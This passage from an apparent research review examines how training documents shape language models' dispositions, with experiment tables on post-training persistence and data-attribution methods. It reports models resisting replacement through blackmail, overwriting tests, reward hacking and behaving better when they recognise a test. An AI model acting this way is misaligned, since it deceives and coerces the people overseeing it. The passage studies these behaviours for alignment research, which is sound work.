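Even if r is zero, the model scores 45% when it guesses on 90% of the questions and 31% when it guesses on 62%. The fall from 45% to 31% in the filtering experiment could therefore, in principle, reflect less guessing by a model that never had a bad leaning. But a model that never guesses could also score 45% by firmly choosing the misaligned action on 45% of the questions, which would be much more worrying.

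Researchers can check whether a model has a real preference on each question by swapping the answer letters or rewording the prompt. A model with a real preference should choose the same action after these changes, while a guessing model will do so only about half the time. Researchers can also include questions in the same format that have an obvious answer and nothing to do with AI. If the models differ on those too, the intervention has changed how well they handle the test.

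### How many responses and how many runs

For rare behaviours, the difficulty is seeing enough cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, one model tried to overwrite its tests in 0.09% of cases and another in 0.02%. A standard formula gives the number of responses needed from each model to tell two such rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With p₁ = 0.0009 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is roughly 17,600, and researchers could expect about 16 attempts from one model and 3 or 4 from the other. With only 1,000 responses each, they would usually see at most one attempt from either. Telling apart rates of 45% and 31% takes only about 185 responses per model.

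Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sets the smallest change that a test can reliably detect at 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. For each of two traits, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings each, and based the statistics on the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts.

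Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. On the 30 questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Researchers who run a null test before comparing models will know how large a difference can arise by chance.

Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate for one model, but it doesn't show how a second training run on the same text would turn out. Two such runs sometimes produce very different results. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 with different seeds on the same data, which included 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. When asked for their names under one particular system prompt, some copies never answered "Hitler", while others did up to 90% of the time.

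An exact permutation test accounts for this variation by treating each training run as one observation. For example, Jose and Stastny compared four runs that scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment with five that scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the difference in training had no effect, any four of the nine scores would be equally likely to belong to the first group. There are 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, so the probability that the first group would have the four highest is 1/126, or about 0.008.

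A two-sided test also counts differences at least as large in the opposite direction. In this case there were none, so the result stayed at 0.008. When the groups are the same size, however, the reverse arrangement always produces an equally large difference, which doubles the smallest possible p-value:

| Runs in the two groups | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
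| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With three runs in each group, this test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the groups' scores don't overlap. With one run in each, researchers can't estimate the variation between runs, however many questions they ask. They can borrow an estimate from other experiments, but then the conclusion depends on whether runs in those experiments vary by a similar amount. Most large studies have this limitation because pretraining several models on each corpus is expensive.

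### Self-report and behaviour

Asking a model about its values is much easier than building a realistic task, but the answers can be misleading. The two models that followed Baines and colleagues' charter in 90% and 13% of their choices gave similar answers in conversation. Both could recall the charter, and they favored following rules over making a profit in roughly equal shares of their answers. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often used ideas from the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

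Researchers need to measure what models do, usually by having another model grade the results. Kaplan argues that an imperfect grader matters less in a comparison, because its biases cancel out if they are the same for both models. But inserted documents change what a model talks about, which can affect the grader. When Hu and colleagues checked their smallest model after training it on documents in which Claude never cheats, they found that the grader had often flagged it for reward-seeking when it was only reciting facts from the documents. That error doesn't cancel out, because the control model has no such facts to recite. People have to read a sample of flagged responses from each model to find such errors.

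A reasoning model's final answers can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One test then measured how often the model turned down resources or access that it didn't need. The table shows how far this rate fell, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

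| Share of harmful advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 75% | 1 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 100% | 12 | 43 |

The model's internal activations shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, matching its behaviour with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide about half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect.

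Korbak and colleagues had their models reason before every answer, so their tests could have missed a similar change. This is only a possibility, because Kaplan's model was much smaller and was trained on example answers rather than documents. Rerunning the chat tests without reasoning would be an easy way to check.

### Awareness of being tested

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave better when they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all distinguish the two internally. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure this awareness. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test without prompting, or show it a finished transcript and ask whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The first method misses models that recognize a test but don't mention it. The second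 shows whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether it did so during the task.

Awareness of being tested is a particular problem for document experiments because the intervention may change it. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs facing dilemmas like those safety researchers use as tests. A model trained on them might recognize such a dilemma and behave well for that reason. Both sets of documents could have this effect, so this explanation would also fit the chat results at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues mention this possibility, which they did not control for.

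Removing documents, by contrast, may make a model less able to recognize a test, because a filter for text about AI also removes articles about how developers test their models. If the unfiltered model behaves well partly because it recognizes the test, the experiment will understate the harm done by the removed text.

Researchers should therefore measure awareness of being tested in every model they compare, and vary how artificial the scenarios look. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question resembled a test, and found that the most test-like questions showed no less change than the others. This is mildly reassuring about that experiment, but a more capable model could use cues that the raters didn't notice. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model has good reason to suspect a test when a scenario gives it powers that no real user would.

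### Traits that appear only in familiar contexts

Training can also produce a trait that standard tests miss because it appears only when the prompt resembles the training text. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When the user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip, the rate was 8.7%.

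The effect was stronger with code. Copies of GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to programming less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers to such questions as Python strings, a copy trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

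This is compatible with the advice to test far from the inserted text, because a test can keep the setting close to that text while measuring a different behaviour. In the fishing example, the setting was close to the training data, but the model had learned to poison recipes and went on to give other kinds of bad advice. Imitation alone can't explain this new behaviour. Korbak and colleagues' chat and tool-using tests mostly changed both the setting and the behaviour, so they could have missed a trait tied to the setting.

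A better design would vary the two separately:

| | Behaviour described in the documents | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting that resembles the documents** | Could be recall | Shows a broader trait tied to a familiar setting |
| **Ordinary setting** | Shows that the behaviour carries over | Shows a general disposition |

The control model should be tested on the same prompts, because an unusual prompt can change behaviour by itself. Dubiński and colleagues did this in an experiment where the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When similar wording was placed around the test questions, copies of GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on average. Copies trained on secure code almost never did, so the wording alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

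These experiments used example answers rather than documents, and nobody has shown that stories about AI produce traits that depend on context in the same way. But Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail by saying that Claude partly stopped acting as itself when a prompt read like the opening of a dramatic story, which would be a trait of this kind. A removal experiment on science fiction should therefore include both scenarios written like science fiction and plain ones. If filtering improved behaviour only in the scenarios written like science fiction, a test limited to ordinary office tasks would show no effect, even though stories about AI had contributed to the trait.

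## Testing whether the effect survives post-training

People use models that have been through post-training, so an effect that exists only in a base model can't explain how a released assistant behaves. Post-training aims directly at the assistant's conduct and could erase whatever the documents did. To find out, researchers give the same post-training to the model trained on the documents and to its control, then compare the gap between their trait scores before and after:

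share that survives = (gap after post-training) / (gap before post-training)

Post-training usually moves both models' scores, so a change in one model's score doesn't show what happened to the documents' effect.

### The argument that post-training dominates

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project takes a sceptical view of the whole subject. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI develops goals of its own, and some readers objected that such stories might cause the misalignment they are meant to warn about.

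The group replies that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values. Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic wanted, and little like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, and to care about it more than most people who write on the internet or most fictional robots do. When it misbehaves, for example by flattering users, the group usually blames what post-training rewarded. The group also expects reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems to grow from 1–10% of training compute to about half by 2026, and to instil goals such as succeeding at tasks and seeking power. It concedes that no formal argument links a stage's share of compute to its share of influence on values.

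The AI Futures Project cites experiments by Hu and colleagues, whose models lost most of their extra reward hacking after simple post-training. This is a fair summary of the largest effects, but some smaller ones survived.

The comparison with the Terminator is less persuasive because it rests on ordinary use, which post-training covers well. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a scenario that its safety training had not covered. One reader of the essay similarly objected that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when it faces situations outside its post-training. Both sides can agree that post-training prevails where its guidance is clear, but they disagree about what happens where that guidance is missing or unclear.

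### Persistence after ordinary post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. These are the rates of misaligned choices when the prompt told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Documents about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 33.5% | 31.3% |
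| Filtered out | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Alignment documents added throughout | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Misalignment documents added throughout | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misalignment documents added only at the end | 42.6% | 38.1% |

After post-training, the model trained on alignment documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline, and did about as well on questions that had not been used to generate documents. The results under the prompt "You are an AI assistant" give a fairer estimate of how much of the effect survived, because that prompt resembles the one used for the base models. The gap on the article questions fell from 36 points before post-training to 29 after, so about 80% of the effect survived.

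Before post-training, the model given misalignment documents throughout training was 6 points worse than the baseline on the article questions. After post-training, it was 8 points better than the baseline without a system prompt and about 13 points better when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers who tested only the base models would have wrongly concluded that the documents made the finished assistant worse.

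These results are weaker evidence against the sceptics than they first appear. The post-training data included 150,000 safety conversations, but these mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why post-training made the model with alignment documents slightly worse. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that an effect can survive post-training that hardly addresses the trait.

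The comparison with other open models supports the same conclusion. Under the same prompt, and without the added alignment documents, OLMo-3 7B chose the misaligned option 13% of the time and OLMo-2 7B chose it 8% of the time. Those models also had different pretraining, so post-training may not explain their low rates, but a developer can evidently reach a low rate without adding those documents.

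### Reinforcement learning in the same direction

Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class:

1. fine-tuning on general chats and tasks, with no added documents
2. documents about Claude's constitution, then the same fine-tuning
3. the documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
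4. the documents, then answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs

All four models then went through reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. The researchers tested them throughout on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, on questions about the constitution, and in an automated audit. They report that the benefit of the documents and the good examples survived, and that both combined well with reinforcement learning.

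Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the third and fourth also had better fine-tuning data and no version had that data without the documents. More importantly, the reinforcement learning encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

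Another of their experiments supports the sceptics' view that details of post-training matter. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts behaved equally well but also reasoned about its values.

### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

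Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In Li and colleagues' method, model spec midtraining, the documents discuss a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but explained them by affordability in one and by a liking for American things in the other. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese.

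The first copy preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both had the same post-training, so the documents must account for the difference. But models trained on the documents and general instructions, without the cheese chats, adopted the values less strongly. The fine-tuning strengthened values that the documents had supplied, so it makes little sense to ask which stage mattered more.

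Li and colleagues repeated this with a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data were simple one-turn conversations. The test put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that the company might replace it. These are the rates of harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
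| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same result. In Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning worked as well when there was enough data. Both methods then brought the rate close to zero, so the test can't show whether the documents still contribute anything at that point. The comparison across amounts of data also used only one training seed.

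Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models and got similar rates, except that the documents' advantage in Qwen3-32B was smaller (11% against 14%). They then replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec. The documents' benefit was much less robust than the original paper had indicated. They had to reconstruct the training code and the contrary answers, so differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.

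### The ship-dispatch task

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues tests what happens when later examples conflict with the documents. A model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages and can follow either a charter or a profit motive. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first, with further rules for ties. The charter ignores price. Under the profit motive, the dispatcher hires the crew with the lowest total cost.

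The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on documents about charter-following dispatchers, documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, or unrelated text. After general instruction training, each copy trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version, the crew that the charter selects is always also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives. The test then used cases in which the motives disagree. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

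| Example assignments | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the choice. Replacing 164 examples with ones that favoured profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%.

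The 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens, but the two quantities aren't comparable, because only those 164, 2% of the examples, show which motive to follow. They also lowered the rate for the model with unrelated text from 37% to 5%. The documents' own effect, the gap between the first two columns, shrank from 53 points to 8.

The effect of the profit documents survived better. Compared with unrelated text, they lowered charter-following by 32 points when the examples were ambiguous and by 39 points when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. Some of these models' answers were unreadable, which makes the comparison less exact. Baines and colleagues call this the only clear case of resistance, and the same documents lost most of their effect in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. Each figure comes from one training run, so the asymmetry could be due to chance, but it shows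 why a conflict test should be run in both directions.

The researchers also varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest crew. After ambiguous examples, the model with charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew as the premium rose. After the 2% of conflicting examples, it was much less likely to do so. Testing at only one premium could therefore make the remaining effect look larger or smaller than it is.

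### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers hope that documents will lead models to behave well in situations the fine-tuning examples don't cover. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents improved compliance with the other two, but the models still broke those clauses often. In a second task, the models learned about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning on programs that used four of the rules improved the models' use of those four but worsened their use of four others, which appeared only in the documents.

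The documents also worked partly because some of them contained demonstrations. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest described the practice in general terms. In Gemma 3 12B, the full set raised charter-following from 22% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning. When Baines and colleagues used only the general descriptions, the rate rose to 37%, about a third of the full set's gain. An insertion experiment that mixes the two types will therefore overstate the effect of descriptions.

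The effect also depends on the kind of post-training. The researchers trained another Gemma model on ambiguous assignments in two ways. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% relative to the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and the model with the documents and the control both chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. Either motive earned the reward equally well, so the models may have learned whichever was easier to apply. This experiment used grafting, so the results may differ when the documents come before post-training.

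### When the documents excuse a behaviour

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could limit what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating. Reinforcement learning that rewards such hacks can make a model more misaligned in unrelated situations. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it becomes much less misaligned elsewhere than it would without that prompt.

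The researchers moved that message from the prompt into about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as helping developers find and fix faults in their tests. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents mixed with ordinary text. By the usual tests of belief, the insertion worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably.

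Next came reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that passing them generally required a hack. The models trained on documents became more misaligned than those without them. One of the tests, a blackmail scenario, complicates the comparison, because the documents alone had raised misbehaviour in it from almost nothing to about 90%. Without that test, the average misalignment scores were as follows:

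| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Documents approving of hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents as without them. When the researchers fixed the faults in the environment, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model with documents only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to hack.

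Jose and Stastny explain the failure by distinguishing between adding an association and overriding one. The model presumably learned in pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad character. A few hundred million tokens can change the model's statements about hacking, but may leave that association in place, or even strengthen it by mentioning hacking so often.

As a positive control, they tried to add a link that the model didn't already have. They trained it on about 19,000 documents reporting that AIs which hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The model's ethical answers became much more consequentialist only when it had both trained on these documents and learned to hack. The documents had shaped what the model learned from reinforcement learning, just as Li and colleagues' documents shaped what a model learned from chats about cheese.

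This control shows that documents can influence reinforcement learning. It doesn't establish that overriding is the problem, because the two sets of documents differ in many other ways. The researchers acknowledge that the message that hacking is helpful is also a new association.

The content of the documents suggests another explanation. A published sample praises AIs that find a loophole and tell their developers about it, but reinforcement learning rewarded the hack whether or not the model reported it. A model that had learned that good AIs disclose their hacks might infer from its own unreported hacks that it was a bad AI. Training a model on documents that describe unreported hacks as permitted in these exercises would test this explanation.

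### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that an effect can fade even when later training has nothing to do with the trait. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents favourable to animals, or on a similar number of questions and answers, and then on unrelated instruction examples. A 26-question test gave these scores for compassionate reasoning:

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Documents | Questions and answers |
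|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference that was no longer significant. But both models had trained on material favourable to animals, so the documents could still have had an effect even though the models tied. Both scores rose between the second and third rows, probably because the unrelated examples improved the models' answers to questions in general. The document model had trained on more text about compassion, 5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million, so its early lead may have come more from the quantity of text than from its format.

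Compared with a model trained on documents about urban density, the model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people, whom those documents never mentioned. This broader effect was still significant after further instruction training. The test had only 15 questions, so the result is encouraging rather than firm.

### Why the experiments disagree

What the later training taught about the trait explains much of the disagreement:

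| Experiment | Bearing of later training on the trait | Effect of the documents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Slight | Mostly remained |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Pushed the same way | Remained |
| Li and colleagues, cheese | Fitted either value | Determined which value the model adopted |
| Baines and colleagues, ambiguous examples | Fitted either motive | Largely determined the choice |
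| Baines and colleagues, 2% conflicting | Pushed the other way | Mostly lost in the charter models |
| Jose and Stastny | Rewarded conduct that the documents excused | Misalignment increased |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | None intended | Lead over questions and answers lost |

Documents seem to matter most where later training doesn't determine the model's choice. The last row doesn't fit this pattern. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training is responsible, because they trained a finished assistant on documents while Tice and colleagues started from base models. Order can't be the whole explanation, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh also saw a large drop after supervised fine-tuning in an experiment that began with a base model.

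The amount of text is another likely reason. Their documents totaled a few million tokens, whereas even Tice and colleagues' late insertion used 500 million. Baines and colleagues varied the amount while keeping the procedure the same. In Gemma 3 12B, a million tokens of midtraining had no visible benefit after ambiguous fine-tuning, while 50 million raised charter-following by 43 points over the control.

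The results also depend on how closely the test resembles the documents. Korbak and colleagues used some of Tice and colleagues' documents and found better scores on questions close to the documents, but the benefit mostly disappeared in more realistic tasks. Some of the effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on using questions that resemble the documents.

As sceptics argue, a little post-training that bears directly on a trait can outweigh a great deal of earlier text. The earlier text still matters, because no developer can demonstrate the right conduct for every situation. Nearly all of this evidence concerns concentrated synthetic documents. In the closest test of ordinary web text, Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data. After post-training, this still lowered the misaligned rate on the article questions by 6 points under the prompt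 asking for good behaviour.

### A set of fine-tuning tests

Researchers can learn more by giving each pair of models several kinds of later training:

| Later training for both models | What a remaining gap shows |
|---|---|
| None, or only enough to teach the answer format | The documents changed the model at the start |
| Realistic post-training | The effect could exist in a released assistant |
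| Examples that fit both the trait and its opposite | The documents influence what the model learns from unclear examples |
| The same examples, with a few percent conflicting | The effect can withstand some contrary evidence |
| Reinforcement learning on related tasks | The effect can withstand rewards for success |

The control model must also receive every one of these treatments. Otherwise, the fall from 90% to 13% that Baines and colleagues found would seem to measure the change in the documents' influence, when much of the fall came from the examples' direct effect.

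Any single share of conflicting examples is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to try several, such as 0.5%, 2% and 10%, in both directions. These fine-tunes are short and can all start from the same trained model. They don't replace repeating the document stage with new seeds, though, because every fine-tuned model inherits the peculiarities of that one run.

To explain a trait in an existing assistant, researchers should match the conflicting examples to the developer's actual post-training data. If that data is secret, they can report the share of conflicting examples at which the documents' effect disappears, so that the developer can compare it with the share in its own post-training data.

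## Comparing the result with attribution from a finished model

Before running an insertion or removal experiment, researchers need to suspect some kind of text of causing the disposition. Backward attribution, which starts from a finished model, can suggest one. The two methods can give different results, and sometimes both results are correct.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example had carried slightly more weight. Let θ be the model's final weights, z a training example, and f the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a reply in which the model refuses to be shut down. Then

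influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the loss, which is high when the model predicts z poorly. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction because training on z lowers the loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions where the other examples tightly constrain the weights. ∇f(θ) converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour. With N training examples, adding a second copy of z should change f by about 1/N times the influence, and removing z should change it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

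H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The HAL 9000 result that Turner cited comes from this study and concerned an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For the largest model, the passages that most influenced this reply were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing. For two other replies, in which the assistant planned to make endless paperclips or to gain power, nearly all the top passages came from articles about the dangers of advanced AI. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages for the shutdown reply, including one about Anglican bishops, only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing".

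Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating descriptions of AI, not planning to protect itself. They add that an ability to plan could come from so many examples that none stands out. No single passage explained these replies either. A score of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a passage makes the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Across the eight replies whose scores they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

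The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which language model training does not do. In practice, it approximates a smaller change, in which the finished model fits z slightly better while its weights and outputs stay close to what they were. It can therefore miss larger reorganizations during training. The analysis also covered only pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the replies, and only part of their training text. It provides evidence about how such replies became available to a model before post-training, but little about why a finished assistant gives them rather than others.

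### Checking the scores by retraining

An attribution method ranks some documents highest even if none of them affected the model's behaviour, so researchers need to test whether its scores predict anything. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason they gave is that a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour.

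Later results were better, at least for fine-tuning. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, scored every example, removed a fifth of them and trained again. For each choice of examples, they trained 12 models with different seeds and data orders:

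| Examples removed | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

A classifier for harmful text was less useful than the influence scores for choosing which examples to remove. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. The influence scores were also informative across their whole range. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

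Some of this difference probably reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities had less effect than selecting them by score.

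Scores calculated with Qwen or Llama models also worked less well for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores did. Attribution in an open model is therefore uncertain evidence of where a closed model's trait came from. Ranking 5,900 recent examples on one subject is also much easier than ranking the documents in a pretraining corpus.

### Documents that activate a trait-related feature

Researchers can start from a feature instead of a reply. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some concept. The researchers find a feature related to the trait and rank documents by how strongly each document activates it.

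*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this relates to influence functions. It first sets f to the strength of a trait's direction in the activations, so that the score depends less on the wording of a particular reply. In one test, a model recommended violent revenge in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while the method using the trait's direction pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

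They then simplify the formula until all that remains is

score of document x = v · a(x)

where v is the trait's direction and a(x) is the model's activation on the document. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. But the simplification drops the terms that estimate what training on x would do. A high score shows that the model represents a document as related to the trait, which isn't evidence that the document taught the model the trait. When Kowal and colleagues filtered data and retrained, the simple score did well if the training examples resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among mathematics solutions with mistakes in them.

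In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used feature activation to look for the pretraining text behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, fine-tuned control models on good advice in the same fields, and looked for features that were more active in the misaligned models. To test a feature's effect, they added it to the activations of a well-behaved model. Adding one feature of Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored AI, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

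They next ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features that had caused misalignment. The models' own training data is not public, so the pages came from an open corpus. The top-ranked pages included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs.

If such pages had taught the models a malicious character, training on them might make the models show it. Vetter and colleagues chose up to 1,000 pages for a feature, wrote a matching user request for each, and fine-tuned the model to answer with a cleaned-up version of the page. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs, using the pages only as a starting point. Training on these pairs produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with just under 10% incoherent. Similar pairs based on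 random pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model, so the content of the chosen pages affected the result.

The failure with human-written text and the success with model-written pairs both leave open whether the attribution was right. Giving a finished assistant 1,000 web pages is a poor imitation of pretraining, and random pages also made the models incoherent, which suggests that the format was part of the problem. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model-written pairs may attach to the assistant a character it had already learned in pretraining, and the model could have learned that character from quite different pages. They say the direct test would be to add or filter such documents during pretraining or midtraining, which was beyond their computing budget.

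### Why the methods can disagree

| | Influence functions | Feature activation | Insertion and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which examples does this model's behaviour depend on? | Which documents does this model represent as related to the trait? | How does a model turn out with more or less of this text? |
| Usual unit | One example | One document | A whole category |
| Main assumption | Small changes near the final weights predict the effect of real ones | Documents that activate a feature resemble those that formed it | The training runs differ only in the text under test |
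| Typical errors | Matching words instead of meaning; missing documents that repeat one another | Selecting text about the trait that taught the model nothing | Side effects of the filter; a dose or stage unlike the original |

The difference in unit is partly practical. *LoRIF*, a 2026 paper on making attribution more efficient, reports that directly measuring the effect of leaving out single examples took 2,550 training runs for 50 examples in a small model, with 50 seeds. Forward experiments on pretraining text can therefore realistically test only categories.

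A category can matter a great deal even if each document in it has almost no influence. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model's blackmail rate depends on the weight w of a category of stories, where w is 1 in the original corpus and 0 if the stories are missing:

rate = 10 + 30 × (1 − e^(−5w)) percent

An influence function estimates the slope of this curve at w = 1, which is about 1 point per unit of weight. Adding up the influence of every story would therefore predict that removing them all lowers the rate by about 1 point, but removing them actually lowers it from 39.8% to 10%. Removing half of them lowers it by only 2.3 points, because the model learns nearly the same thing from the remaining stories. The slope is still correct, but it describes only the effect of small changes in the stories' weight.

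The bad career advice shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the misalignment rate by about 40 points, from less than 5%. Removing a random fifth of it barely changed the rate, but that doesn't mean the advice was unimportant.

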